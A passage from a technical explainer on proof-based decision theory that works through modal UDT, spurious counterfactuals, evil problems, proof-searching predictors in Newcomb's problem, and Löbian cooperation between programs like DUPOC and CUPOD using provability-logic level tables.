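3. That leaves "action 2 yields 0". Imagine that PA is consistent but proves its own inconsistency. PA would then also prove that the agent takes action 1 and gets 0. The agent's first question would get a no, and its second a yes, because a refuted action implies every outcome. The agent would take action 2, and in this imagined case action 2 pays 10. By Gödel's theorem PA can't rule the case out, so it can't prove that action 2 yields 0.

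The agent takes its default action, which gets it 10 if the default is action 1 and 0 if it is action 2. With the axiom ¬□□⊥, it would get 10 with either default.

A designer who doesn't know how large n should be could let the agent increase it during the search. *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* describes an "escalating" version that moves to a stronger system after every failed search. Each later search can then use the fact that the earlier ones failed, which the agent can't prove in plain PA.

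Even with escalation, the order of actions still matters. Suppose the first search uses plain PA, and the agent faces the universe that depends on PA's consistency. If the agent tries action 1 first, it searches for a proof that action 1 yields 10 while its axioms are too weak, and it never repeats that search. It eventually proves that action 2 yields 0 and takes action 2. If it tries action 2 first, it searches for the proof about action 1 one step later, when it has the consistency axiom, and gets 10.

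A comment on *Third-person counterfactuals* proposes a different way to escalate, in which the agent moves to the next system whenever some action has no provable outcome, up to a fixed maximum n. In this universe, plain PA has no proof about action 1 when the original agent tries that action first, so under this rule the agent would have a reason to continue instead of settling for action 2. The commenter did not work out the details.

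### Evil problems

No single n is enough for every provably extensional problem. The counterexamples go back to *Problematic Problems for TDT*, a post by the LessWrong user drnickbone about timeless decision theory, a forerunner of UDT. Fallenstein translated the idea into provability logic in 2015 and called the resulting problems "evil". An evil problem has a particular program B as its victim:

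```
def U():
    return 5 if A() == B() else 10
```

Any agent can fill slot A. The victim B is modal UDT in the version of this problem where B itself fills the slot, so B's universe compares B's action with itself and always returns 5.

PA proves that B gets 5, so it could prove "if B takes action 1, B gets 10" only by proving that B doesn't take action 1. But if B found a proof of that conditional, it would take action 1. The same holds for every other action, so B finds no proof that any action gets it 10. B then moves on to the outcome 5, which PA proves for every action, and takes the first action in its order.

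Suppose that is action 1. A program that always takes action 2 gets 10 in the same universe, so B is not optimal in the optimality theorem's sense. The problem is still provably extensional, because every agent gets 5 for taking action 1 and 10 for taking action 2.

A stronger version of modal UDT can solve B's evil problem. If there are two actions, the axiom ¬□□⊥ is enough to prove that B takes action 1, so modal UDT with this axiom takes action 2 and gets 10. But the stronger version has its own evil problem, where it takes action 1 and gets 5 by the same argument that applied to B.

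In both evil problems, the payoff is 5 for action 1 and 10 for action 2. Plain modal UDT would take action 2 if the universe program listed those payoffs directly. The problems differ only in how strong the axioms must be to prove each action's payoff.

One response is that these universes merely contain problems slightly too hard for the victim, so a rival wins by proving more or by happening to take the right action, not by using a better principle of choice. This fits Christiano's version of the theorem, since modal UDT does as well as the rival once its axioms prove the rival's action and payoff. Such problems also exist for agents that randomize. In drnickbone's version, there are at least three options, and the prize is for choosing the one that the victim is least likely to choose.

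It is harder to settle whether evil problems are fair. They seem to reward irrationality, but as drnickbone pointed out, defenders of causal decision theory say the same about Newcomb's problem. Causal decision theory counts only what an action causes, so it recommends taking both boxes. Someone who rejects evil problems as unfair therefore needs a reason that doesn't also exclude Newcomb's problem.

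Skalse (2021), in *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses*, gives a version without proof search. An agent may take either a transparent box holding $1,000 or an opaque box. The opaque box is empty if some fixed decision theory, XDT, permits taking it, and holds $2,000 otherwise. If XDT permits only the transparent box, its followers get $1,000, while anyone who takes the opaque box gets $2,000. If XDT permits the opaque box, followers who take it get nothing, though they could have had $1,000 from the transparent one.

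When modal UDT is used as XDT, the agent proves that taking the transparent box yields 1,000 and taking the opaque box yields 0. It takes the transparent box whichever action it tries first. In the evil problem, the action order determined which action the victim took. Here the agent misses the best outcome under either order, so its settings are not the cause.

One reply Skalse considers is that the problem is unfair, but this is hard to defend because the payoff depends only on the action and the boxes have the same contents for everyone. Another is that followers of different theories face different problems, because an agent who knows its own theory can work out what it will do and so assigns different probabilities. But this would also rule out some comparisons in Newcomb's problem, where agents who know their own theories can predict their choices and infer what is in the box.

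One could also say that XDT is right to take the $1,000, because its followers would get nothing if it recommended the opaque box. But a rival who takes the opaque box and gets $2,000 doesn't seem to be making a mistake either. The rational choice would then depend on which theory the agent already follows, and Skalse suspects this amounts to saying that the two agents face different problems.

### Asking about a different program

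The optimality proof applies only if the program that searches for proofs is also the program those proofs are about. Soares and Fallenstein's example doesn't meet this condition. Its search is about a separate program that always returns Low (worth 1), and it may recommend Med (worth 2) over High (worth 3) for that program.

PA proves outcome 3 for High and Med but not for Low, so the search returns whichever of High and Med comes first in the action order. It returns Med in three of the six possible orders.

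It can do worse with other programs. If the program always returns Med, there is a proof of outcome 3 for both High and Low, so a search that tries Low before High recommends the worst action. The default doesn't affect the recommendation in either case.

Step 2 of the optimality proof fails here, because the program doesn't take the action at which the search stops. Stronger axioms don't help, because PA's proof that the program doesn't take that action is still valid.

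*Third-person counterfactuals* partly fixes this problem with a stricter test. An action leads to an outcome only if PA proves that the action implies the outcome and does *not* prove that the program avoids the action. For the program that always returns Low, the test gives no answer about High or Med, whatever the action order. Ideally it would give one, since the payoffs in this example are obvious. But the proofs alone don't distinguish the true value of High from the spurious value of Med.

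## Working out by hand what the agent will do

So far almost every new universe has needed its own argument from Löb's or Gödel's theorem, and these arguments are easy to get wrong. For modal UDT, and for any other agent and universe that modal formulas describe, a short calculation can replace the argument. We fill in a table row by row until the rows stop changing.

We call the rows levels and number them from 0. At each level, "and", "or", "not" and "if" work as usual, and □S is true at level n exactly when S is true at every level below n.

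There are no levels below 0, so at level 0 every boxed sentence is true, including □⊥. At level 1, □S is true if S is true at level 0. At level 2, □S is true if S is true at levels 0 and 1, and so on. If S is false at some level, □S is false at all higher levels. A boxed sentence can therefore switch from true to false as the levels rise, but it can't switch back.

Arbital's *Fixed point theorem of provability logic*, an entry in an online encyclopedia, applies the rule to Gödel's sentence g, which is equivalent to ¬□g:

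| Level | □g | g |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | false |
| 1 | false | true |
| 2 | false | true |

The value a sentence settles on as the levels rise is its actual truth value, so g is true. PA proves a sentence only if it is true at every level, and g is false at level 0, so PA doesn't prove g. Henkin's sentence h is equivalent to □h. It is true at level 0 because □h is true there, true at level 1 because it was true at level 0, and so on, so PA proves it. The same argument gives Löb's theorem for any S for which □S → S holds at every level.

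### Why the value that repeats is the real one

Each level stands for an imagined case in which PA proves something false. At level 0 PA proves ⊥, and therefore everything else. At level 1 PA is consistent but proves □⊥, its own inconsistency. At level 2 it proves □□⊥, and each further level adds a box. None of these cases is real, but PA can't rule any of them out, so a sentence that fails in one of them is not a theorem.

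The converse, that PA proves every sentence that is true at all levels, comes from modal logic. Logicians interpret the box using possible worlds with arrows between some of them, and □S is true in a world if S is true in every world its arrows lead to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Krister Segerberg with a 1971 completeness theorem, which shows that provability logic proves every formula that is true in all worlds of all finite models meeting two conditions. No world has an arrow to itself, and if arrows lead from one world to a second and from the second to a third, an arrow also leads from the first to the third. Whether a formula without variables is true in a world depends only on the world's level, which is the length of the longest chain of arrows starting there. PA proves every such formula that provability logic proves.

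It remains to show that the repeating value is the true one:

1. Suppose S is true from level k on.
2. The sentence □ᵏ⊥, with k boxes in front of ⊥, is true at exactly the levels below k. So "S or □ᵏ⊥" is true at every level, and PA proves it.
3. PA proves only truths, and □ᵏ⊥ is false in reality. Therefore S is true.

If S is false from level k on, the same steps show that "not S" is true.

The action at level n depends only on boxed sentences, which depend only on lower levels, so the calculation isn't circular even though the agent's formula refers to the agent itself. *A primer on provability logic* points out that such self-referential equations have unique solutions among all sentences of arithmetic, so the result also applies to the actual program, not just its formula.

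Arbital uses the number of boxes in a formula to bound how many levels one has to check. Often one can stop sooner. If every boxed sentence is about only the agent's action and the outcome, one can stop once two successive levels have the same action and the same outcome, because the next level only adds a row identical to one already checked.

A computer can do this quickly, because the formulas for a fixed agent in a fixed universe have no variables once they are solved, and the single column of levels is enough for such formulas. For formulas with variables, deciding whether provability logic proves them is PSPACE-complete, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which means it is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies programs that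 read each other's code before they play. Mihaly Barasz and coauthor Marcello Herreshoff wrote a program that computes what such players do, and the group used it to check the paper's results.

### Five and ten by levels

At level 0, modal UDT always takes the first action on its list. It first checks whether PA proves that this action yields the first outcome, and at level 0 every such check succeeds. Neither the payoffs nor the default action affects this.

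In the five-and-ten universe, the payoff always equals the action. Let the possible outcomes be 10 and 5. The table shows the action at each level for both outcome orders and both action orders.

| Outcomes checked | Action tried first | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, then 5 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 10, then 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| 5, then 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 5, then 10 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 5 |

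The agent that looks for the best outcome first, but tries action 5 before action 10, takes action 5 at level 0 and gets 5. At level 1 it checks whether action 5 yields 10. This is false, because the agent took action 5 at level 0 and got only 5. It then checks whether action 10 yields 10. This conditional was vacuously true at level 0, where the agent didn't take action 10, so the agent now takes action 10 and gets 10. From then on, the conditional is true because the agent takes action 10 and does get 10, so its action and payoff stay the same.

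The agents that start with the outcome 5 take 5 in either action order. They act on the first proof they find, and they can prove that action 5 yields 5 without relying on a spurious counterfactual. With this stopping rule, an agent that looks for the worst outcome first gets that outcome.

PA can prove what the agent does only if the action is the same at every level. Whether PA can prove this doesn't affect the payoff here, but it does affect a predictor that relies on proofs.

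### Newcomb's problem with a predictor that searches for proofs

Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem relies on what PA can prove about the agent instead of running a copy of it. The predictor puts 1,000,000 in the second box if PA proves that the agent takes only that box, and otherwise leaves the box empty. The first box holds 1,000 as before. The possible outcomes, from best to worst, are 1,001,000, 1,000,000, 1,000 and 0. With four outcomes and two actions, modal UDT has eight questions to go through.

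In 2015 Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares extended Barasz and Herreshoff's program to modal UDT and ran it on this problem. According to the program, the agent takes its default action, whichever action that is. Fallenstein and Soares thought they had already proved a different result on a whiteboard. They rechecked their proof and found a bug, and the corrected hand proof agreed with the program. Fallenstein had written the code in a hurry and asked others to check it.

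The levels confirm the answer for an agent that tries one-boxing (taking only the second box) first. The second column shows the first question with the answer yes.

| Level | First provable conditional | Action | Second box | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | one-boxing yields 1,001,000 | one-box | full | 1,000,000 |
| 1 | two-boxing yields 1,001,000 | two-box | full | 1,001,000 |
| 2 | two-boxing yields 1,001,000 | two-box | empty | 1,000 |
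| 3 | one-boxing yields 1,000,000 | one-box | empty | 0 |
| 4 and above | none | default | empty | 0 or 1,000 |

At level 0 the agent one-boxes, because that is the first action on its list. The answer to the predictor's question is yes, so the box is full and the payoff is 1,000,000. This payoff refutes "one-boxing yields 1,001,000", so at level 1 the agent moves on to its second question, whether two-boxing yields 1,001,000. The answer is yes because the agent has not taken both boxes at any lower level, so it takes both. The predictor still fills the box, because the agent one-boxed at level 0.

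From level 2 on, the box is empty because the agent two-boxed at level 1. The conditional "two-boxing yields 1,001,000" is still unrefuted after level 1, where two-boxing did yield that amount, so the agent takes both boxes again at level 2 but gets only 1,000. At level 3 it relies on "one-boxing yields 1,000,000", which was true at level 0 and has had no counterexample since, so it one-boxes and gets nothing.

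By level 4, one-boxing has paid 1,000,000 at one level and 0 at another, and two-boxing has paid 1,001,000 and 1,000. Neither action has a single payoff that fits all its rows, so the answer to all eight questions is no. The agent takes its default action at this level and every higher one.

With a one-boxing default, the agent gets 0 rather than the million. It actually one-boxes, but it two-boxes at levels 1 and 2, so PA doesn't prove that it one-boxes, and the predictor leaves the box empty. With a two-boxing default, it would get 1,000.

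The table for the other action order, worked out here by the same rules, is shorter:

| Level | First provable conditional | Action | Second box | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | two-boxing yields 1,001,000 | two-box | full | 1,001,000 |
| 1 | two-boxing yields 1,001,000 | two-box | empty | 1,000 |
| 2 | one-boxing yields 1,001,000 | one-box | empty | 0 |
| 3 and above | one-boxing yields 0 | one-box | empty | 0 |

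Here the agent one-boxes and gets 0 whatever its default is. Two-boxing paid 1,001,000 at level 0 and 1,000 at level 1, so PA proves no payoff for it. PA does prove that one-boxing yields 0. Modal UDT acts on the first proof it finds, however bad the outcome, so it one-boxes. If the designer deleted the questions about the outcome 0, this agent would use its default too, and a two-boxing default would earn it 1,000.

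Fallenstein and Soares's result therefore depends on the action order. Their Haskell code tries the actions in the order a data type lists them, and the default can decide what the agent does only if one-boxing is listed first. In describing the order in words, Fallenstein says only that the agent goes through the actions "in order".

Stronger axioms don't help the agent. Suppose the agent has the extra axiom that PA is consistent, while the predictor has only plain PA. Level 0 then no longer counts for the agent's questions, because PA is inconsistent there. If the agent tries one-boxing first, the first table shifts up by one level and the default still decides. If it tries two-boxing first, it can now prove that two-boxing yields 1,000, since the payoff of 1,001,000 occurred only at level 0. It takes both boxes and gets 1,000, again without using its default. Adding more consistency axioms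 changes only how many levels it takes to reach the same result.

A program that unconditionally returns "one-box" gets the million. It one-boxes at every level, so PA proves that it does, and the predictor fills the box.

The failure comes from the predictor's use of proofs. If the predictor runs the agent instead, the contents of the second box at each level depend on what the agent does at that same level. An agent that tries one-boxing first gets 1,000,000 at level 0. At level 1 it takes both boxes to try for 1,001,000, but the second box is empty, so it gets 1,000. At level 2 "one-boxing yields 1,000,000" is the first conditional that hasn't been falsified, and it stays true because one-boxing pays 1,000,000 each time the agent does it. An agent that tries two-boxing first also ends up with 1,000,000. The problem is provably extensional when the predictor runs the agent, so the optimality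 theorem covers it, but it isn't extensional when the predictor searches for proofs.

LaVictoire's agent with a limit on proof length got the million from a predictor that searches for proofs in PA, because a proof in PA could trace the agent's finite run. Modal UDT's searches have no length limit, so a proof in PA can't trace its run past a failed search.

### Betting on PA's consistency

Fallenstein described a universe that rewards action 1 if PA is consistent and action 2 if it isn't. According to Fallenstein, modal UDT can't prove anything about what either action leads to in this universe, so it takes its default action, which may be the bad one.

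But the published algorithm never reaches its default in this universe. The good outcome is again worth 10 and the bad one 0. We can use the levels to work out what the algorithm does instead. PA is inconsistent at level 0 and consistent at every level above.

| Level | Agent that tries action 1 first | Payoff | Agent that tries action 2 first | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | action 1 | 0 | action 2 | 10 |
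| 1 | action 2 | 0 | action 2 | 0 |
| 2 | action 1 | 10 | action 1 | 10 |
| 3 | action 2 | 0 | action 1 | 10 |
| 4 | action 2 | 0 | action 1 | 10 |

If the agent tries action 1 first, both actions have yielded 0 by level 2, so the agent stops looking for an action that yields 10 and looks for one that yields 0. Action 1 yielded 0 the only time the agent took it, so "action 1 yields 0" holds and the agent takes action 1 again. This time it gets 10, which makes that conditional false. At level 3 only "action 2 yields 0" still holds, so the agent takes action 2, gets 0, and does the same at every later level.

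If the agent tries action 2 first, it takes action 2 at levels 0 and 1, getting 10 at level 0 and 0 at level 1. At level 2, "action 1 yields 10" has no counterexample at the lower levels, because the agent has not yet taken action 1, so it takes action 1. PA is consistent at that level, so the agent gets 10, and it keeps taking action 1 at every higher level.

Fallenstein's remark would be true of a slightly different agent. If the designer drops the questions about the worst outcome, the agent that tries action 1 first finds no proof to act on from level 2 onwards, so it takes its default action.

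Fallenstein didn't count the bad outcome against the agent, arguing that we can't expect an agent to choose well if it can't prove from its axioms what its actions lead to. That defence still holds when the agent takes action 2, because PA proves no payoff for action 1, which the agent should have taken. But the agent with the opposite list has the same axioms and gets 10.

### Two universes in which no modal agent can do well

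One might hope that some better modal agent copes with proof-searching predictors in general. Patrick LaVictoire showed that none does, with an example that he worked out together with Marcello Herreshoff. It uses two universes, each with the actions a and b and a good and a bad outcome:

- Universe 1 gives the good outcome if PA proves that the agent takes a.
- Universe 2 gives the good outcome if PA proves that the agent takes b.

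A program that always takes a gets the good outcome in the first universe, and one that always takes b gets it in the second. LaVictoire claims that no modal agent gets the good outcome in both.

The proof uses the lemma that any given modal agent takes the same action at level 0 in every universe. This is because the agent's formula mentions the universe only inside boxes, and every boxed sentence is true at level 0. Modal UDT takes the first action on the list at level 0, but another modal agent may take a different one.

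1. Suppose an agent gets the good outcome in both universes. Then PA proves that it takes a in Universe 1 and that it takes b in Universe 2.
2. What PA proves is true at every level, including level 0. So at level 0 the agent takes a in Universe 1 and b in Universe 2.
3. By the lemma, it takes the same action in both at level 0, which is a contradiction.

LaVictoire explained the last steps using Gödel's theorem. PA proves that if PA is inconsistent, the agent acts the same way in both universes. A proof in PA that it acts differently would therefore also prove that PA is consistent, which Gödel's theorem rules out if PA is consistent.

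Modal UDT does well in whichever universe rewards the first action on its list. Suppose that action is a. In Universe 1, the agent takes a at every level and gets the good outcome. In Universe 2, it takes a at level 0, where the outcome is good, and again at level 1, where the outcome is bad. At level 2 it switches to b, and it takes b at every level after that. So the agent really takes b, the action that Universe 2 rewards, but it still gets the bad outcome because it took a at the lowest two levels and PA cannot prove that it takes b.

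The lemma also limits how much a designer can gain by repairing modal UDT for Newcomb's problem. To get the million from a proof-searching predictor, a modal agent has to one-box at level 0. It then one-boxes at level 0 in every universe with the same actions and outcomes, including one where the predictor fills the second box only if PA proves that the agent takes both boxes. PA can't prove this about an agent that one-boxes at level 0, so the second box stays empty.

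LaVictoire called the problems that the optimality theorem covers "truly one-player". In these problems, the universe runs the agent, and only the agent searches for proofs. His two universes are among the simplest problems in which the universe also searches for proofs. He regretted the name "modal UDT" because the agent fails here at something an updateless theory ought to handle.

The two universes reward the existence of a proof and not the action. That is only a weak reason to call them unfair, since a predictor has to base its prediction on something, and looking for a proof is an obvious way to predict a program that one can't run. The restriction to modal agents matters more. Barasz and colleagues proved that what one modal agent does against another depends only on their formulas, and not on how their code is written. What a program does can depend on how the code is written if it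 reads the text of its universe. Such a program could contain the full text of both universes and return a when it recognizes the first and b when it recognizes the second, and both facts would be provable in PA by tracing its execution. It would get the good outcome in both universes, but it would no longer recognize a universe if someone renamed a variable in it.

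## Setting the default when other programs are searching for proofs too

LaVictoire's two universes reward an agent for what PA proves about it. An opponent that searches for proofs has much the same effect, because its move depends on what it can prove about the agent. The simplest case is a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in which two programs read each other's source code before they move. The payoffs are again 3 for defecting alone, 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating alone.

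A program could cooperate only with exact copies of itself, but then one renamed variable would end the cooperation. A program that searches for proofs can respond to what its opponent does, however the opponent's code is written. Here are two such programs, where C means cooperate and D means defect:

```
def DUPOC(opponent):
    if PA proves "opponent(DUPOC) == C": return C
    return D

def CUPOD(opponent):
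    if PA proves "opponent(CUPOD) == D": return D
    return C
```

Barasz and colleagues call the first program FairBot. The other names come from *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) and stand for "defect unless proof of cooperation" and "cooperate unless proof of defection". Swapping C and D turns each program into the other.

Since PA proves only truths, DUPOC never cooperates with a program that defects against it, and CUPOD never defects against a program that cooperates with it. CUPOD therefore looks friendlier.

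### Copies do the opposite of their default

Suppose two DUPOCs meet. Let A mean that the first cooperates and B that the second does.

1. PA proves □B → A and □A → B from the two programs' code.
2. A proof of "A and B" contains a proof of each half. PA therefore proves □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B).
3. By Löb's theorem, PA proves A ∧ B, so both searches succeed and both programs cooperate.

For two CUPODs, let A mean that the first defects and B mean that the second defects. The same three steps then show that both defect. The program that cooperates by default gets 1 against its copy, and the program that defects by default gets 2 against its own.

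Barasz and colleagues remark that mutual cooperation and mutual defection both seem consistent for two FairBots, and that the "positive criterion for action" decides between them. A DUPOC cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates, and defects otherwise. When it plays a copy of itself, Löb's theorem supplies that proof. To make copies cooperate, a designer therefore has to make cooperation the action that requires a proof.

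When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what a DUPOC would do against its copy, around 95% wrongly guessed that its search would run out and it would defect. A common reason was that the proof would have to show that the program finds a proof that it finds a proof, and so on forever. The proof of Löb's theorem avoids this regress by using a sentence that refers to itself.

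The three steps don't assume the programs are identical. Two FairBots cooperate even if they use different programming languages, and often if they use different axioms. According to Barasz and colleagues, they can cooperate when one searches for proofs in PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent and the other searches in PA plus the axiom that PA is inconsistent. By contrast, two copies of Slepnev's 2011 agent stopped cooperating when they checked their actions in different orders.

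### DUPOC against CUPOD

If the two programs have an oracle, the level calculation settles all three matches. In the last row, DUPOC's move comes first.

| Match | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUPOC and DUPOC | C, C | C, C | C, C |
| CUPOD and CUPOD | D, D | D, D | D, D |
| DUPOC and CUPOD | C, D | D, C | D, C |

In the mixed match, both programs take their default actions because their proof searches fail. PA can't prove that CUPOD cooperates or that DUPOC defects, because each does the opposite at level 0. DUPOC gets 3 and CUPOD gets 0.

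DUPOC and CUPOD do equally well against a program that always cooperates or always defects. CUPOD does worse only when its opponent is also searching for proofs.

### When the search has a limit

A proof search needs a limit to be sure of finishing, so DUPOC(k) and CUPOD(k) search only proofs of at most k characters. If k is too small, the program takes its default action even against an opponent with one line of code. For example, CUPOD(10) cooperates with a program that always defects, because no proof that the program defects fits into ten characters, while CUPOD(10⁹) finds a proof and defects.

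To show that two copies of DUPOC(k) cooperate, one needs a version of Löb's theorem that keeps track of proof length. Critch (2016) proved such a theorem, and Critch and colleagues use the following form. Let p[k] be a statement about the number k, such as "two copies of DUPOC(k) cooperate", and let □ₙ mean "there is a proof of at most n characters that". Suppose the proof system proves, for all k above some threshold,

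□ₙ p[k] → p[k], where n = f(k).

Then it proves p[k] for all k above some second threshold, provided that f(k) exceeds a certain multiple of log k once k is large. A proof about DUPOC(k) must contain the number k, which alone takes about log k digits.

For DUPOC, f(k) is k, which easily meets the condition. Two copies of DUPOC(k) therefore cooperate for all sufficiently large k, and two copies of CUPOD(k) defect. The theorem doesn't establish how large k must be.

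With a limit on proof length, Löb's argument needs an assumption about the proof system. The argument uses the fact that if a sentence has a proof, one can prove that it does, and this second proof must not be too long. Critch and colleagues assume that its length is at most proportional to that of the first. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues replaced this assumption with a theorem about a particular system in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (November 2026). Their bound is a polynomial of degree 16, which is enough because the argument applies it only to proofs that are very short compared with k. They verified the whole argument in the proof checker Lean.

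The search order doesn't affect what DUPOC(k) does, because the program looks for a proof of one particular sentence and its action depends only on whether a short enough proof exists. The order does affect the running time. Critch and colleagues' version goes through all strings alphabetically, which takes exponentially long, but if both programs tried the known proof first, they would cooperate in a fraction of a second.

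For the mixed match, Critch and colleagues conjectured the same result as with an oracle but left it open. The result would follow if the proof system were symmetric between cooperation and defection. DUPOC(k) and CUPOD(k) are mirror images, so they would then have to make opposite moves, and DUPOC(k) can't be the one that cooperates with a defector. But the proof system need not be symmetric. A proof that a program cooperates might be shorter than the corresponding proof that its mirror image defects, so that only one of them fits within the limit.

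Duclaux and colleagues settled the question for a system designed to be symmetric. They add two symbols to PA, one for each action, and an axiom that one symbol stands for 0 and the other for 1, without specifying which. Exchanging the two symbols throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. The mixed match then takes a few steps:

1. Suppose DUPOC(k) finds a proof that CUPOD(k) cooperates with it. DUPOC(k) then cooperates.
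2. Exchanging the symbols gives a proof that DUPOC(k) defects against CUPOD(k).
3. That is false, and the system proves only truths, so DUPOC(k) can't have found its proof.
4. CUPOD(k) looks for the mirror image of the same proof, so its search fails too.

Both programs therefore use their default for every k, however small. This doesn't settle the match for systems that treat the two actions differently.

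### Cooperation by default is hard to prove

DUPOC cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates, and it may be unable to prove this about an opponent that cooperates by default. Duclaux and colleagues give the example of a program that defects if it proves that its opponent is CUPOD(k), and otherwise cooperates. Against DUPOC(k), this program's search fails, so it cooperates. But DUPOC(k) will cooperate only if it can prove that the search fails.

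With an oracle, DUPOC can't prove this, because PA can't prove that any sentence is unprovable. DUPOC therefore defects against a program that cooperates with it. If the searches have a limit, PA can check every candidate to prove that a given search fails, but this proof may be far longer than k.

No general method can always produce a short enough proof that a program's search fails and it takes its default action. One counterexample is a program that looks for a proof of at most k symbols that it defects, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. Finding such a proof would make the program cooperate, which would make the proof's conclusion false. So there is no such proof, and the program defects by default. If there were always a proof of this within the limit, the program would have found it and cooperated.

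Duclaux and colleagues show that proving cooperation in the match with DUPOC(k) would answer an open question in logic. The question is how long a proof must be to show that no proof of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction. Logicians know the length must be at least some fixed positive power of n, but not whether a length of about n is enough.

The same difficulty affects attempts to improve on DUPOC, which gets only 2 from a program that always cooperates when it could get 3. Barasz and colleagues' PrudentBot also defects by default. It cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it, and PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent proves that the opponent defects against a program that always defects. If the opponent is another PrudentBot, it defects against that program only because its own search for a proof fails, and proving that the search fails requires the extra axiom.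 With plain PA for both searches, two PrudentBots would defect against each other. Critch and colleagues asked whether a version with limited searches exists. Duclaux and colleagues built one, but whether two copies cooperate depends on how long a proof that a search fails has to be.

Two other programs from Critch and colleagues search for a proof of a conditional about their own action, as modal UDT does. CIMCIC cooperates if it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates", and otherwise defects. DIMCID defects if it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", and otherwise cooperates.

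Duclaux and colleagues proved that DIMCID defects against every program once k is large. Critch and colleagues had expected it to cooperate with a program that always cooperates. If DIMCID provably defects, then "if I cooperate, my opponent defects" has a provably false premise, so it is provable too, and DIMCID responds by defecting. By Löb's theorem, it follows that DIMCID provably defects. This is the five-and-ten error again, so DIMCID never uses its default. CIMCIC avoids the error because it takes the action in the premise when it proves its conditional. A proof that it doesn't cooperate would make it cooperate, so no such proof exists.

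This also shows that DUPOC and DIMCID defect against each other, which was another problem that Critch and colleagues had left open. CUPOD against CIMCIC remains open. With an oracle, the levels show that both use their default, so CUPOD cooperates and CIMCIC defects. When proof searches are limited, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are possible too, and the result again depends on how long proofs of failure have to be.

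Duclaux and colleagues also tested which programs survive in a population where the more successful ones become more common. They used eight programs, including DUPOC and CUPOD, and assumed that proofs of failure are too long to find. All 1,000 randomly chosen starting populations reached full cooperation, with DUPOC surviving in every one and CUPOD in none. Under the opposite assumption, 959 populations reached full cooperation, and the other 41 were still defecting when the simulation ended.

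### When the players prefer different outcomes

In the comments on *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, Slepnev wrote that solutions such as Löbian cooperation work only because they "privilege one of the outcomes apriori". DUPOC's code doesn't refer to the payoffs, so two DUPOCs would cooperate even if mutual defection had the highest payoff. Löb's theorem leads them to whichever outcome they were programmed to look for.

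A later alternative to Löb's theorem has the same feature. Critch (2023), in *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, explains a result by James Payor. If PA proves □(□x → x) → x, then PA proves x. For cooperation in a group, x means "everyone cooperates", and each member cooperates if PA proves □x → x. The proof is short:

1. Whatever □x says, x implies □x → x. PA therefore proves □x → □(□x → x).
2. With the assumption, this gives □x → x.
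3. PA has now proved □x → x, so it also proves □(□x → x). By the assumption, it proves x.

The argument doesn't need a self-referential sentence, and *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* estimates that it makes such proofs about three times as efficient. But if x means "everyone defects" and each member defects when PA proves □x → x, the lemma implies that everyone defects.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the players can easily agree to favour mutual cooperation. Consider instead a game in which two programs, P and Q, can each play X, play Y or stay out. If both play X, P gets 3 and Q gets 2. If both play Y, P gets 2 and Q gets 3. Any other combination gives both 0.

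Suppose P plays X if PA proves that Q plays X, and Q plays Y if PA proves that P plays Y. Otherwise, each stays out. If PA were inconsistent, P would play X and Q would play Y. PA therefore can't prove that Q plays X or that P plays Y, so both stay out.

Now let both programs compromise. P first looks for a proof that Q plays X, then for a proof that Q plays Y, and matches the first move it can prove. Q does the same, but starts with Y. Both are now willing to accept either outcome, yet they still get nothing:

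| Level | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | X | Y |
| 1 | Y | X |
| 2 and above | stays out | stays out |

If both start with X, both play X at every level, and if both start with Y, both play Y. The outcome order therefore determines whether they meet and which of them gets the 3. Each designer would like both programs to use the order that favors their own, so choosing a common order is itself a bargaining problem. Barasz and colleagues noted that programs like FairBot turn any finite game between them into a coordination or bargaining game, but that this gives no insight into how to resolve it.

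Searching in the same order is still not enough if one program rejects the first outcome. Suppose P searches for a proof of X and then of Y, while Q searches only for a proof of Y. With plain PA, both stay out, because P plays X at level 0. If both add the axiom that PA is consistent when they search for Y, level 0 no longer counts for that search, and both play Y.

Critch and colleagues pose a related problem about a prisoner's dilemma with a third action, encroaching, which is more tempting and more harmful than defecting. They ask for a program that first aims for mutual cooperation, then for mutual defection, and encroaches if neither works. The program should cooperate with DUPOC and defect against a program that defects if it proves its opponent defects and otherwise encroaches. With an oracle, no modal agent can do both, because at level 0 it makes the same move in both matches, as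 in LaVictoire's two universes. A program with a limited search might be able to do both, because a long proof can show that a much shorter search fails.

Choosing a default is easier than choosing which outcome to aim for. *Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* starts from a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone, and picks an outcome that is better for some players and worse for none. Each program plays its part in the better outcome if it proves that all the others play theirs, and otherwise plays its equilibrium strategy. By Löb's theorem, the programs reach the better outcome, and a player who substitutes a different program can't gain by triggering the fallback. DUPOC follows this pattern because its default, defection, is the equilibrium strategy in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, whereas CUPOD's default, cooperation,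 is not part of any equilibrium. If several outcomes improve on the equilibrium, the programs' designers still have to choose the same one.

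## Testing whether a choice comes from the theory or from the settings

A different default or action order sometimes gets an agent a better outcome, and sometimes no setting helps. When a proof-based agent chooses badly, the fault may lie in its settings, its axioms, the problem, or the whole idea of judging actions by what is provable about them. Four tests help to tell these apart:

1. List the outcomes that the agent can prove for each action, and check whether each action has exactly one.
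2. Change the outcome order, the action order and the default, and see whether the agent gets something else.
3. Give the agent stronger axioms.
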